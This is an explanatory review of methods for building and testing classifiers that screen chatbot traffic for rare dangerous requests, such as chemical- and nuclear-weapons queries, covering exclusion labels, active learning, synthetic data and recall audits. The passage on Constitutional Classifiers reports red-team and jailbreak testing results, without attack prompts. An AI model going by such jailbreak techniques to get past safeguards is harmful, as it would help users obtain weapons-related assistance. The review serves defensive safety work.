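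These thresholds decide when to accept a class. The equivalent for exclusions is to require stronger evidence before ruling out a rare class. On CIFAR-10, UPS excludes a class when its predicted probability is below 5%, which is half of each class's base rate. The same ratio would give a threshold of 0.005% for the dangerous class in the running example. This would avoid ruling out that class for nearly every message by default, but the developer would have to trust the model to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in 20,000.

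Kou and colleagues instead set each category's threshold using its frequency in a fully labelled validation set. If a category applies to 2% of that set, they assign it to the 2% of training items with the highest scores for it. This protects uncommon categories as long as they appear in the validation set. If the developer's validation set contained no dangerous messages, the rule would not label any training items as dangerous.

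In a related approach, *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) adds reliable pseudo-labels only in numbers that keep the class proportions of the training set known, then corrects the classifier for those proportions. Unknown proportions in the unlabelled data therefore cannot distort training in the way Pham and colleagues describe. However, the method still requires finding reliable pseudo-labels for the rare class, which is the hardest part of screening.

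### Rejecting only what is both rare and uncertain

A low ranking may not be enough to exclude an answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition for exclusion. Its method trains language models on questions without an answer key, mostly in mathematics, and has the model answer each question 32 or 64 times. Earlier methods reward the most common answer as if it were correct, which reinforces mistakes when the answers are widely scattered. This method rewards the most common answer only if it makes up at least 37.5% of responses and leads the next one by more than 12.5 percentage points.

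An answer is penalised only if it makes up less than 12.5% of the responses to a question and the model was at least as uncertain while writing it as it was on average for that question. Uncertainty here means how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. A rare answer that the model wrote with more confidence than average is not penalised, since it could be a correct solution that the model seldom finds.

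The table shows the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on two sets of competition problems.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Rejecting all rare answers | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| Rejecting no answers | 1.2% | 37.7% |

The second condition seems to matter, but the difference of 4.8 points on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems. Yan and colleagues also report that nearly all the rejected answers to AMC problems were wrong. A high rate is easy to reach here, because a mathematics problem has countless wrong answers and a rare answer is nearly always wrong.

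The method did worse than simple majority voting when the same model answered physics problems, with 29.5% accuracy against 31.6%. The model was too weak in physics to give consistent answers, and it wrote correct answers in several equivalent forms, which split the vote. As a result, the method seldom found an answer to reward.

A developer could apply the same two conditions to message topics by having a model classify each message many times. If the model occasionally answered "chemical weapons" with confidence, the rule would keep that class as a candidate. The rule would help less with a class the model has hardly learned. On the mathematics problems, correct answers had lower uncertainty than wrong ones on average, but a model that has learned little about chemical weapons might be uncertain whenever it gave that answer. Its correct answers would then be both rare and uncertain, and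 the rule would reject them.

### Never excluding the dangerous class

The random exclusions that Kim and colleagues used can rule out the true class whenever the given label is wrong. *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for unreliable labels that keeps two candidate classes for each image, the given label and the model's current first guess, and excludes all the others. On a version of CIFAR-100 with artificial labelling errors, the true class was usually one of these two. Keeping more candidates made false exclusions less likely, but it also made the right candidate harder to identify, and accuracy fell.

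A developer could protect the dangerous class in the same way by keeping it as a candidate for every message. Training on exclusions alone would then fail, because no label would ever rule out the dangerous class. A classifier that gave every message a 100% probability of being about chemical weapons would satisfy every exclusion and have a direct loss of zero. SCARCE would not work either, since it needs known negatives for each class. The developer would need some ordinary labels for benign messages to teach the classifier that most messages are harmless.

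A compromise is to withhold exclusions only where a mistake is most likely. Suppose the developer withholds the label "not chemical weapons" from the 1% of messages that a model rates most dangerous, and experts read those 10,000 messages instead. At thirty seconds each, this would take 83 hours. If 80 of the 100 dangerous messages were among them, the experts would find up to 80 positive examples, and at most 20 false exclusions would remain. Those 20 would be the dangerous messages that the model rated lowest, so a checker with similar training would probably miss them too.

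## Exclusions compared with other remedies for scarce examples

Nobody appears to have published a test of complementary labels on toxic, hateful or abusive text, and probably nobody has published one on requests about weapons. The methods don't prevent such a test. Ishida and colleagues showed how to combine exclusions with ordinary labels, so a developer could also use any available positive examples.

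The nearest work on harmful text is *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024). Several annotators label each text, and the method assumes that at least one of them chose the right class. Their answers therefore form a candidate set, which in effect excludes any class that nobody chose. But the annotators named classes rather than ruling them out, and if they split between "toxic" and "not toxic", the set excludes neither. The method also needs a small set of texts with correct labels.

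Developers of safety classifiers have mostly dealt with scarce examples in other ways, such as searching real traffic for more of them or having a language model write them. Exclusions could help with some of these methods but could not replace most of them.

### Searching real traffic

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described a moderation system based on active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every message with their latest classifier. They then chose some messages at random, some that scored above a threshold for a harmful category, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

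The experiment compared active learning with choosing every message at random. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production messages and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The table shows four of the eight categories.

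| Category | Share of random messages | Share of chosen messages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17-fold |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17-fold |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21-fold |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22-fold |

At these rates, 2,000 labels would include about 13 hateful threats instead of fewer than one. Classifiers trained on the chosen messages also improved more in every category.

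A 22-fold increase would help less in the running example. It would raise the share of dangerous messages from 0.01% to 0.22%, so 2,000 labeled messages would include about four dangerous ones.

A developer could use exclusions to choose messages in the first round, before having a classifier that recognises the dangerous class. In the earlier example with 900 benign subtopics, ruling out 891 of them raised the share of dangerous messages about 100-fold. That calculation assumed a complete class list and no mistakes. If another 50,000 messages were on unlisted topics, they would remain after the exclusions, and the share would be about 0.17%, slightly lower than with active learning.

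The two approaches would also find different messages. A high score picks out messages that resemble known dangerous ones, while exclusions leave messages that don't resemble any listed benign topic. Exclusions could reveal a new kind of danger missing from the classifier's training data, along with many unusual but harmless messages.

### Writing the missing examples

Developers can also have a language model write dangerous messages. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic, starting from a "constitution", a written list of what to block and what to allow. The list for chemical weapons blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals, for example, but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. They built the classifiers in four steps:

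1. Have a language model without safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Use another model to remove any refusals that got in by accident.
3. Translate and paraphrase the examples, and add jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
4. Train classifiers on the results, plus a pool of harmless conversations.

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the third step. A chatbot with the classifiers blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without. The classifiers also led the chatbot to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic (19 of 5,000 sampled conversations). However, all the attempts were aimed at the same ten questions, and they also used their jailbreak dataset to set the classifiers' thresholds. Recall could be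 lower on the varied requests real users might make.

An earlier prototype covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it. None of the 113 jailbreaks they submitted got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Improved methods cut the refusal rate for the same constitution to 1.74%. These methods included a much longer list of harmless categories, but Sharma and colleagues also changed the thresholds and the training data, so it is unclear how much the longer list helped.

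Exclusions cannot replace this method, because they can only label messages that already exist. If the data contain no request for a particular nerve agent, exclusions cannot create one. They could supply harmless examples, but most messages that a weak model can confidently label "not chemical weapons" are about unrelated topics such as cooking, and a classifier learns more from harmless messages that look dangerous.

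*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained mainly to make that distinction. Of its 1.26 million training prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. Its developers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose. For example, a request for help with arson that mentions accelerants might be paired with a question about how fire investigators detect them, so the classifier can't treat the word "accelerant" as proof of danger.

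A classifier can learn the wrong signal when its harmless examples don't match the harmful ones. For an early version, the developers translated only harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers corrected this by translating both kinds of prompt.

On average across seven public test sets, the smaller of the two released versions missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch about 90 of the 100 dangerous messages in the running example and wrongly flag about 43,000 benign ones. Its false-positive rate on real traffic would probably be lower, since these test sets contain many borderline prompts.

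A weak model would help little in making such pairs, because the harmless half is the hardest for it to exclude from the dangerous class. But *HaloGuard 1.0* could make exclusions more useful, because it divides everyday harmless requests into 524 subcategories, covering subjects such as programming, health and creative writing. A developer could use these as a list of benign classes, and the poem about autumn would then belong to one of them. The list was meant for writing prompts, so the developer would first have to check how much real traffic it covers.

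### When synthetic examples add little

Synthetic examples can look realistic but do little to improve a classifier. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, using 362 photographs of simulated injuries on actors and medical dummies. Real examples were slow to produce, since four hours of preparation and photography typically yielded only 8 to 16 usable images.

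Zhang and colleagues used several image generators to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. For comparison, they expanded it with AugMix, which only distorts and blends copies of the real photographs. No generator did consistently better than AugMix across five kinds of injury. The generated images were also too easy to classify. Classifiers trained on the AugMix images had 11–45% higher recall on good generated images, about 50 selected from each of several generators, than on comparable real photographs.

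The results were similar for photographs of welds, where the generators had 500 real images per class to work from. Average recall across good and defective welds was 80.5% with AugMix and between 75.4% and 77.8% with the generators.

These were photographs, and text may be different. The OpenAI team's older experiments provide some evidence on harmful text. The table shows their classifiers' area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic as the team added training data. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier catches more harmful messages with fewer false alarms.

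| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful threats | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.393 | 0.165 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled production messages | 0.621 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

Synthetic examples helped with hateful threats, but labelled production messages helped much more in the other two categories. The team had designed the synthetic set mainly to correct errors about hateful content, so this was not a fair test of synthetic self-harm examples. Language models also write much better text now than they did in 2022. In another test, the team added twice as many synthetic examples as the existing training set contained, without checking their labels, and the classifier got worse.

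Real traffic was useful even without labels. Markov and colleagues added 100,000 unlabelled production messages to the classifier's public training data, and trained it to represent public and production messages in similar ways. Its score for self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.281, a much larger gain than the synthetic examples gave. When the training data already included labelled production messages, the same technique raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632. This is mildly encouraging for exclusions, which also let a developer train on real traffic before anyone has found many positive examples in it.

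### Using synthetic examples to find real ones

Synthetic messages don't need to be perfect if their only purpose is to locate real ones. Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SYNAPSE-G*, describe a method developed at Google that works this way:

1. Have a language model write examples of the rare class. These are the seeds.
2. Turn the seeds and all the unlabelled messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and link similar ones in a graph.
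3. Give each seed a score of 1. Repeatedly replace each unlabelled message's score with the average of its neighbours' scores, so that messages close to many seeds end up with high scores.
4. Have a person or a language model label the highest-scoring messages. Add these labels to the graph and repeat.

One test of the method used 39,565 social media comments, of which 6.5% were marked as targeting transgender people. A language model had written 1,000 comments on related topics, but only 19 of them fitted this class. Starting from those 19, the method found 28.6% of the real positives after labelling 2.4% of the comments, and 40.8% after labelling 5%. That works out to about 78% positives among the first 950 labelled comments, but only about 31% among the next 1,030.

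Tavakkol and colleagues also tested a simpler method, a basic classifier trained on the same lists of numbers using the 19 seeds and 19 known negatives. It found about as many positives when it scored 8,000 comments in each round, and more when it could score them all. A developer who has already processed every message to build the graph could probably score every message too.

The team has used its method to screen content under a large number of abuse policies, many of which had almost no labelled examples, but gives no results from that work.

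The dangerous class in the running example is 650 times rarer than the positive comments in this test, so most messages near a seed would probably be benign. The developer could use exclusions to remove obviously harmless messages before building the graph. Removing 99% of the benign messages would raise the share of dangerous ones to about 1% and reduce the number of pairs to compare by a factor of about 10,000.

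The seeds still have to cover the different ways people ask for dangerous help. In a simplified mathematical model of the method, Tavakkol and colleagues prove that using more varied seeds finds more of the positives, though it often wastes more labels.

### Training on positives, negatives and unlabelled data

Of the methods researchers have tested on offensive content, positive-negative-unlabelled training is the closest to learning from exclusions. It uses a few labelled examples of both classes and many unlabelled ones. The exclusion "not chemical weapons" provides a known negative in this kind of yes/no problem, and SCARCE, from Wang and colleagues, splits every exclusion task into such problems.

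Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent VLMs Guided Self-Training with PNU Loss*, started with 100 labelled examples. (They are a different group from the one that developed SCARCE.) Their method has five steps:

1. Train a small classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Take its 500 most confident predictions on unlabelled posts. Ask a large model to judge each post twice, once as a strict moderator and once as a user who values free expression. Each role sees the other's reasons before giving a final answer.
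3. If both roles agree with the classifier, give the post a cautious pseudo-label. The target is 0.67 instead of 1 for an offensive post, and 0.33 instead of 0 for a harmless one.
4. If either role disagrees, keep the post as unlabelled data.
5. Retrain the classifier on everything, and keep the new version only if it does better on a separate development set. Repeat with the next 500 posts.

The setting γ determines how disputed posts affect training. At zero, the classifier ignores them. Otherwise, part of the loss comes from disputed posts and positives if γ is positive, or from disputed posts and negatives if γ is negative. The negative setting is closest to learning from "not offensive" exclusions. The table shows macro-F1 scores for two collections of memes. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each class, then averages the two scores.

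| Setting | Hateful memes | Misogynous memes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled examples only | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Full method, γ = −0.1 | 68.4 | 60.0 |
| Full method, γ = 0 | 72.7 | 68.8 |
| Full method, γ = 0.1 | 71.5 | 73.5 |
| Full method, γ = 0.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the pseudo-labels, since the scores were already much higher at γ = 0. Using negatives with the disputed posts lowered the score by 4.3 points on hateful memes and 8.8 on misogynous ones. This is the most direct evidence on harmful content against relying on negatives and unlabelled data, but it is limited because Wang and colleagues tried only one negative value of γ. Their unlabelled data were also posts the models disagreed about, whereas SCARCE assumes that the known negatives are a random sample of all negatives.

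The experiment also provides little evidence about rare classes. The loss takes the share of offensive posts as an input, and the team set this to 50% because other values gave worse results. In the running example, 50% would be 5,000 times the true share. The method also needed more than 100 labels, because the development set contained about 1,000 more. A random set of 1,000 messages in the running example would probably contain no dangerous ones.

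The large model did better than the small classifier it helped to train, scoring 74.6 on hateful memes and 81.6 on misogynous ones without any training on them. Ordinary labels from a model that recognises the dangerous content this well are likely to be more useful than exclusions, which are more relevant when no such model is available.

A related method needs only two groups of unlabelled messages, one with a larger share of positives than the other. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, have a language model sort texts into "probably positive" and "probably negative". They estimate the true share of positives in each group from 50 labelled examples, train a classifier with a loss that accounts for these shares, and use the classifier to sort the texts again.

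One of the six tests was to classify an AI system's responses as safe or dangerous. Accuracy rose over five rounds, while three other ways of learning from the same labels did poorly. The paper shows these results as curves, without exact figures.

Exclusions naturally produce two such groups, the messages that a model has cleared and those that remain. If no dangerous message has been cleared, the loss used by Asano and colleagues is identical to SCARCE's loss for the dangerous class. Unlike SCARCE's loss, theirs can also correct for false exclusions, but only if the developer knows how many dangerous messages are in each group. Fifty labels would not be enough to estimate this, because even if 1% of the remaining messages were dangerous, a sample of 50 would contain half a dangerous message on average. Asano and colleagues also warn that the method works poorly when the two groups have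 nearly the same share of positives, and here the shares would differ by only about one percentage point.

### A combined design

The evidence suggests using exclusions to filter out harmless messages, then reserving scarce positive examples and expert time for the rest. Nobody has tested this design as a whole, and the figures below are calculations for the running example.

1. Have experts write or check a small set of dangerous requests. Include some that are disguised as questions about plumbing or homework.
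2. Have a cheap model clear messages by labelling them "not chemical weapons", but only when it is very confident. First try the rule on the experts' requests, and make it stricter if it clears any of them. Suppose it then clears 99% of the benign messages and, by mistake, 10 of the 100 dangerous ones. That leaves 10,089 messages, 90 of them dangerous.
3. Use the experts' requests as seeds to search the remaining messages, and send the closest matches to the experts. If the search worked as well as it did on the social media comments, the experts would find about 37 dangerous messages by reading 504.
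4. Use the experts' decisions as ordinary labels. The dangerous messages can serve as new seeds and as patterns for more synthetic examples. The harmless ones are real messages that look dangerous, which are the kind of negative example a classifier most needs.
5. Train the classifier on all of these, plus a sample of the cleared messages as ordinary benign examples. Use it to score new traffic, and repeat the process.

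Someone reading messages at random would have to read about 370,000 to find 37 dangerous ones. The search in the third step is the least certain part of the calculation, because the dangerous messages would still be about seven times rarer than the positive comments in the original test.

Whether that search is worthwhile depends on how long the experts need to read each message. At thirty seconds each, they could read all 10,089 in 84 hours and find all 90 dangerous ones. At five minutes each, reading everything would take about 840 hours, while reading 504 would take 42.

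The first clearing step can save money even when a developer has a powerful model that recognises dangerous requests, because that model would then process only about one message in a hundred.

The main weakness is that the cheap model cleared ten dangerous messages. Experts would never see them, and some could enter the training data as benign examples. OpenAI's system always included some random messages for labelling, but a random sample of the cleared messages would almost certainly miss all ten, as would the spot checks discussed earlier.

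A better check would be to search the cleared messages for close matches to the dangerous ones experts have confirmed. Experts could read the closest few hundred, and the developer could leave the other close matches out of the training data. This might find a disguised request that resembles a known one, but it would miss a disguise nobody has seen before.

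## Testing a screening classifier with few dangerous examples

Developers must measure how many dangerous messages a screening classifier misses, but every dangerous example they set aside for that test is one fewer for training. Exclusions can replace most of the ordinary labels needed to estimate the classifier's overall accuracy. They are much less useful for estimating recall, the share of dangerous messages the classifier catches. That estimate requires hundreds of known dangerous messages or hundreds of thousands of checks on unflagged messages.

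### Estimating accuracy from exclusions

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, describe a way to test an AI system on questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't cardiovascular. The method needs one specialist for each of K classes:

1. Choose a specialist at random for each item, and ask whether the item belongs to that specialist's class.
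2. Record a "yes" as an ordinary label and a "no" as an exclusion.
3. Have the AI system classify the items, and count how often its prediction avoids the excluded class.

That count overstates accuracy, because most wrong predictions avoid the excluded class too. Let A be the system's accuracy. If the specialists make no mistakes, a right prediction always avoids the excluded class. A wrong prediction matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), since the random choice of specialist makes every wrong class equally likely to be the excluded one. The share of predictions that avoid the excluded class is therefore:

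q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, suppose there are ten classes and 900 exclusions, and the system predicts the excluded class 20 times. Those 20 predictions are certainly wrong. Exclusions detect only one error in nine, so the estimated number of errors is 180, and the estimated accuracy is 80%. This is the unbiased estimate that Ishida and colleagues derived for training in 2019, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

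Multiplying by K − 1 also multiplies the noise. With n exclusions, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n ordinary labels. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of exclusions that carry as much information as one ordinary label:

1 + (K − 2)/A

With ten classes and 80% accuracy, this is 11. It rises quickly when the system is weak and the class list is long, reaching 71 with 16 classes and 20% accuracy.

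The random questions also produce some ordinary labels, and Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. With ten classes, 1,000 questions would yield about 100 ordinary labels and 900 exclusions. At 80% accuracy, the calculated standard error would be 4.0 percentage points from the ordinary labels alone, 4.4 from the exclusions alone, and 3.0 from both combined. The exclusions as a group are therefore nearly as informative as the ordinary labels.

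The developer has to choose the specialist for each message at random. If each message went to the specialist whose topic it most resembles, the excluded classes would be the ones that the system is most likely to confuse with the right one. If half of the system's errors matched the excluded class, instead of one in nine, the formula would give an estimate of 10% for a system whose true accuracy is 80%.

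False exclusions also lower the accuracy estimate. With ten classes, each correct prediction that a specialist wrongly rejects counts as nine errors. If a share η of exclusions is false, and that share is the same for items the system got right and wrong, the estimate falls by η(KA − 1) on average. This formula is not in the paper but follows from the same reasoning. With ten classes and 80% accuracy, a false-exclusion rate of 1% would lower the estimate to 73%.

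### Tests on finance, medicine and agent design

Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on collections whose correct labels were known. No specialists took part. A program generated the exclusions from those labels, so none were false.

A small OpenAI model was 77.97% accurate on 10-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when scored with every available ordinary label. Samples of 300 ordinary labels gave an average estimate of 78.3%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Samples of 300 exclusions gave 77.0%, with a standard error of 8.0 points. Combining 300 ordinary labels with 2,700 exclusions gave 77.97%, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

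Two other tests imitated how specialists divide work. In one, a language model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, each of which would have its own analyst. In the other, it sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. The table shows the estimated accuracy and its standard error in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Labels used | 496 financial reports | 3,269 financial reports | Medical abstracts |
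|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 70.4% ± 1.0 |
| Exclusions | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| Both | 18.0% ± 6.5 | 22.6% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

The standard errors for the smaller financial collection imply about 31 ordinary labels and 465 exclusions, which is what one random question per report would produce. Although there were 15 times as many exclusions, they gave a much less precise estimate than the ordinary labels did, because there were many industries and the model was usually wrong. The exclusions were far more useful for the medical abstracts, where accuracy was higher.

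The last experiment used exclusions to improve an AI system. ADAS and AFlow are programs that have a language model propose workflows for answering questions, score each workflow on a small validation set, and use the scores to look for better ones. Yin and colleagues replaced the usual accuracy score with one based on exclusions. On graduate-level science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts, the resulting workflows did better than several designed by people. For the medical abstracts, ADAS found a workflow that first lists the key medical principles in the text and then uses them to choose a disease category. The experiment compared these workflows with hand-designed ones, so it does not show how much worse the search did with exclusions than it would have with ordinary labels.

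They tried two scores, the raw share q and the accuracy calculated from it. With ADAS, the raw share produced better workflows for the science questions (47.2% against 42.4%) but worse ones for the medical abstracts (61.6% against 67.8%). They attribute this to the extra variance of the calculated accuracy. But the formula magnifies real differences between workflows as much as it magnifies the noise, and both scores rank the same workflows in the same order. The gap must therefore come from how the search responds to the size of a score, or from chance. Chance could easily matter, because the validation set for the science questions had only 88 items. With one exclusion per item, the standard error of an accuracy estimate near 47% would be about 12 points.

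### From accuracy to recall

Yin and colleagues found that their estimate remained valid on both real-world collections, even though the classes were unequal in size. But it estimates overall accuracy, which falls by only 0.01 percentage points if a classifier misses every dangerous message in the running example. For a ten-class classifier with 80% accuracy, a developer would need about 176 million exclusions to reduce the standard error to 0.01 percentage points.

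The individual answers are not much more helpful. As calculated earlier, asking one random question about each of the million messages would confirm only about ten dangerous ones, and the developer would have to estimate recall from those. The chemical-weapons specialist would need 833 hours to find them, spending thirty seconds on each of about 100,000 messages.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same difficulty with programs that scan records of AI agents for rule violations. People check whatever such a program flags, so false alarms do limited harm, and the main question is how many of the real violations it finds. How precisely a test can measure this depends only on the number of known violations in the test set, and a random sample contains few if violations are rare.

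Suppose a classifier catches all n dangerous messages in a test. The highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for a clinical trial in which no patient has a particular side effect:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

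For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Drug companies use it to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The table applies the exact formula to the running example.

| Dangerous test messages, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Random messages needed to find that many, on average |
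|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10 million |

Reading three million messages would take 25,000 hours, so a developer would almost certainly have to fill most of a 300-message test with examples written for it.

To catch all 300 dangerous messages reliably, a classifier needs a true miss rate well below 1%. A classifier with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time, and one with a 0.1% miss rate would do so 74% of the time. A single miss in 300 raises the test's upper limit on the true miss rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

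The calculation also assumes that the test messages are independent. If a developer writes 30 dangerous requests and has a language model paraphrase each one ten times, the classifier may catch or miss all ten versions together. In that case, 300 successes provide only as much evidence as 30, and the miss rate could still be 9.5%. Independent messages can also be unrepresentative. A classifier that catches every undisguised request for nerve agents in a test may still miss requests that look like plumbing questions.

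### Checking the messages that the classifier passed

A developer can test the classifier without known dangerous messages by having experts read a random sample of unflagged traffic. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100,000 unflagged messages is dangerous, the experts would have to read about 300,000 and find no dangerous ones. At thirty seconds each, this would take 2,500 hours.

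In the running example, that limit corresponds to about ten missed messages in a million. If reviewers also checked the flagged messages and found 90 dangerous ones, the developer could conclude that recall was at least about 90%. For a class ten times rarer, the same audit would prove almost nothing about recall, because only ten messages in a million would be dangerous and a classifier that missed them all would still be within the limit.

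Smaller audits can be almost useless. If 1 in 100,000 unflagged messages is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no dangerous messages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this limit for tests of AI models. If harm is rare enough compared with the largest test a developer can run, finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the test prompts are. Counting borderline answers as harmful can make the event common enough to measure, but the test then measures a broader category than the original harm.

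A developer could also finish an expensive audit without knowing whether the classifier misses any dangerous content. The standard way to calculate an exact range for a rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for rare events, the lower end of this interval often stays at zero until the sample is extremely large.

Each clean result in such an audit is itself an exclusion ("not chemical weapons") and could be false. If the experts recognise only half of the dangerous messages they read, 300,000 clean results support a limit of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Replacing the experts with a language model would save time, but the developer would need to know the model's recall, which is also hard to measure with few dangerous examples.

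Counting flags and correcting the total for the classifier's error rates cannot replace the audit. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that such a correction becomes meaningless when about one report in a thousand is a true case. The problem is worse when only 1 in 10,000 messages is dangerous. If the developer estimated the false-positive rate at 1.1% when it was 1.0%, the corrected count would be off by more than 1,000 messages, over ten times the number of dangerous messages.

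### Sampling suspicious messages more often

Reviewing suspicious-looking messages at a higher rate makes an audit more efficient, provided that the developer corrects for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this daily. It selects items with high risk scores more often, then weights each result by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so a reviewed item with a 1 in 50 chance represents 50 items. The risk score affects which items are reviewed, but does not count as evidence that an item violates a policy.

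Researchers have used the same idea, called importance sampling, to test classifiers. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant (2020) developed a version that adjusts the sampling as labels arrive, for data with as few as one positive in a million. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adapts importance sampling for rare categories when a developer can obtain very few labels.

For example, suppose the classifier catches 90 of the 100 dangerous messages and leaves 990,000 messages unflagged. Suppose also that eight of the ten it misses are among the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest danger scores. If experts read those 10,000 and a random 10,000 of the other 980,000, they will find the eight. A random sample of 20,000 unflagged messages would contain 0.2 dangerous ones on average.

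The other two dangerous messages are much harder to measure. The second sample will almost certainly contain no dangerous messages, but the rule of three then allows up to 294 among the 980,000, nearly three times as many as exist in all the traffic. If the experts found one, it would represent 98 messages, and the estimated number of misses would jump from 8 to 106. *Counting the Uncounted* likewise warns that a single chance observation can change a rate based on a handful of cases several-fold. Score-based sampling is good at finding the classifier's near misses, but experts would still have to check a huge number of the messages scored as clearly harmless to measure the misses among them.

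### A test of a nuclear-weapons classifier

These limits apply to one of the few published tests of a classifier for weapons requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported how the classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration performed on synthetic prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless prompts and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

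These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 315 prompts in total, the classifier missed about 12 of 230 harmful ones and correctly passed about 85 harmless ones. The 95% confidence interval for its recall would then be roughly 91–97%. This is good evidence that the classifier recognises most harmful requests of the kind tested.

The test gives much less information about false alarms. The classifier made no mistakes on 85 harmless prompts, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.5%. Suppose 100 of a million conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but it might also flag anywhere from none to about 35,000 harmless ones. The share of flagged conversations that were dangerous could therefore be anywhere from less than 0.3% to 100%. Anthropic would have needed to test about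 30,000 harmless prompts without a mistake to show that the false-positive rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2% as the share of harmless conversations marked harmful, then corrected it to the share of harmful conversations marked harmless. In the million conversations above, the original description would mean about 52,000 false alarms, while the correction means about five missed dangerous conversations.

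All these ranges are calculated as if the synthetic prompts were a random sample of real conversations, but they were not. Anthropic acknowledged that they were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". It had also refined the classifier over several rounds of tests and feedback from the agency. If the reported figures come from prompts that influenced those changes, they probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new prompts.

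Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of the traffic to its chatbot, Claude. It flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put the subject in the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. The company concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic, but did not publish a recall or false-positive rate for that traffic. The red-teamers' queries show that the classifier can catch deliberately concerning prompts in normal use, but they are not enough to estimate the share of real attempts it misses.

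Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, questions whether the classifier is needed. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. A recall test cannot settle this, because it measures whether the classifier recognises dangerous requests, not whether the chatbot could have given a dangerous answer.

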